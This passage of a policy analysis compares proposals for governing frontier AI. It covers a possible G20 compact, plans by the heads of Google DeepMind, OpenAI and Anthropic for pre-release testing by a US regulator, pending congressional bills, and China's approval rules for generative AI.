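"Independent checks" could mean anything from an auditor the developer hires to foreign inspectors with access to the weights, and the difference would determine whether the compact restrained a home regulator at all. The G20's clear advantage is that its members include all six large countries that stayed out of the September statement. But it works by consensus and its declarations aren't binding, so the United States or China could weaken the text or ignore it afterwards. The most likely result is a common set of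 principles, and perhaps a promise to share incident reports.

### An American regulator for everyone?

In June and July, Demis Hassabis, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, published their own plans for regulating AI. All three want independent outsiders to test frontier models before release. According to *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026), they also want a single body to set standards, certify companies and restrict access to models that are too dangerous. All three want the United States to lead.

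Amodei and Hassabis disagree about how much power the government should have. Amodei wants a federal agency that can block a release, much as the FAA can refuse to certify an aircraft. Hassabis proposes a body like FINRA, which American stockbrokers fund and which regulates them under government supervision. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Submission would be voluntary at first, but later required for deploying a model in the United States. The White House was reviewing a similar proposal in July, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

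An American body would be easier to create than an international one, and it could act quickly. It would also affect the whole world, because few developers would build a frontier model that they couldn't sell in the United States. But a receiving state would have no vote in it and no right to see its evidence. The Council on Foreign Relations expects allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to let an American body funded by industry set international standards, and the June shutdown would give them good reason to be.

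Three bills before Congress, the MONITOR, FRONTIER and SAFE AI Acts, would each put a new regulator in the US Commerce Department, and none appears to give a foreign or international regulator a role. Any of them would still help other countries indirectly if it replaced unpublished rules with a law they could read.

Rasser goes further and proposes an American review agency with a path towards mutual recognition among allies. Britain's institute would be an obvious first partner. But the United States would have to recognise British testing in return, and so far it has treated that testing as something it can stop at will.

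### China's own approvals

China controls the release of AI products more openly than the United States does. Its interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a company to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a service that could influence public opinion. The rules don't cover models that a company develops without offering them to the public in China, so they don't require a licence for training runs.

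Much of the review concerns political content. The James Madison Institute points out that the government's veto extends to what AI products may say. It is much less clear how carefully officials test for dangers such as cyberattacks, or whether they have ever held back a leading Chinese model because of such dangers. Officials could censor strictly and still approve a dangerous model that avoided forbidden topics.

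Foreign governments have no part in the Chinese process either. If a Chinese developer publishes a model's weights, people abroad can use the model without their own government's approval. That government can't tell from the Chinese approval whether anyone tested the model for the risks it cares about.
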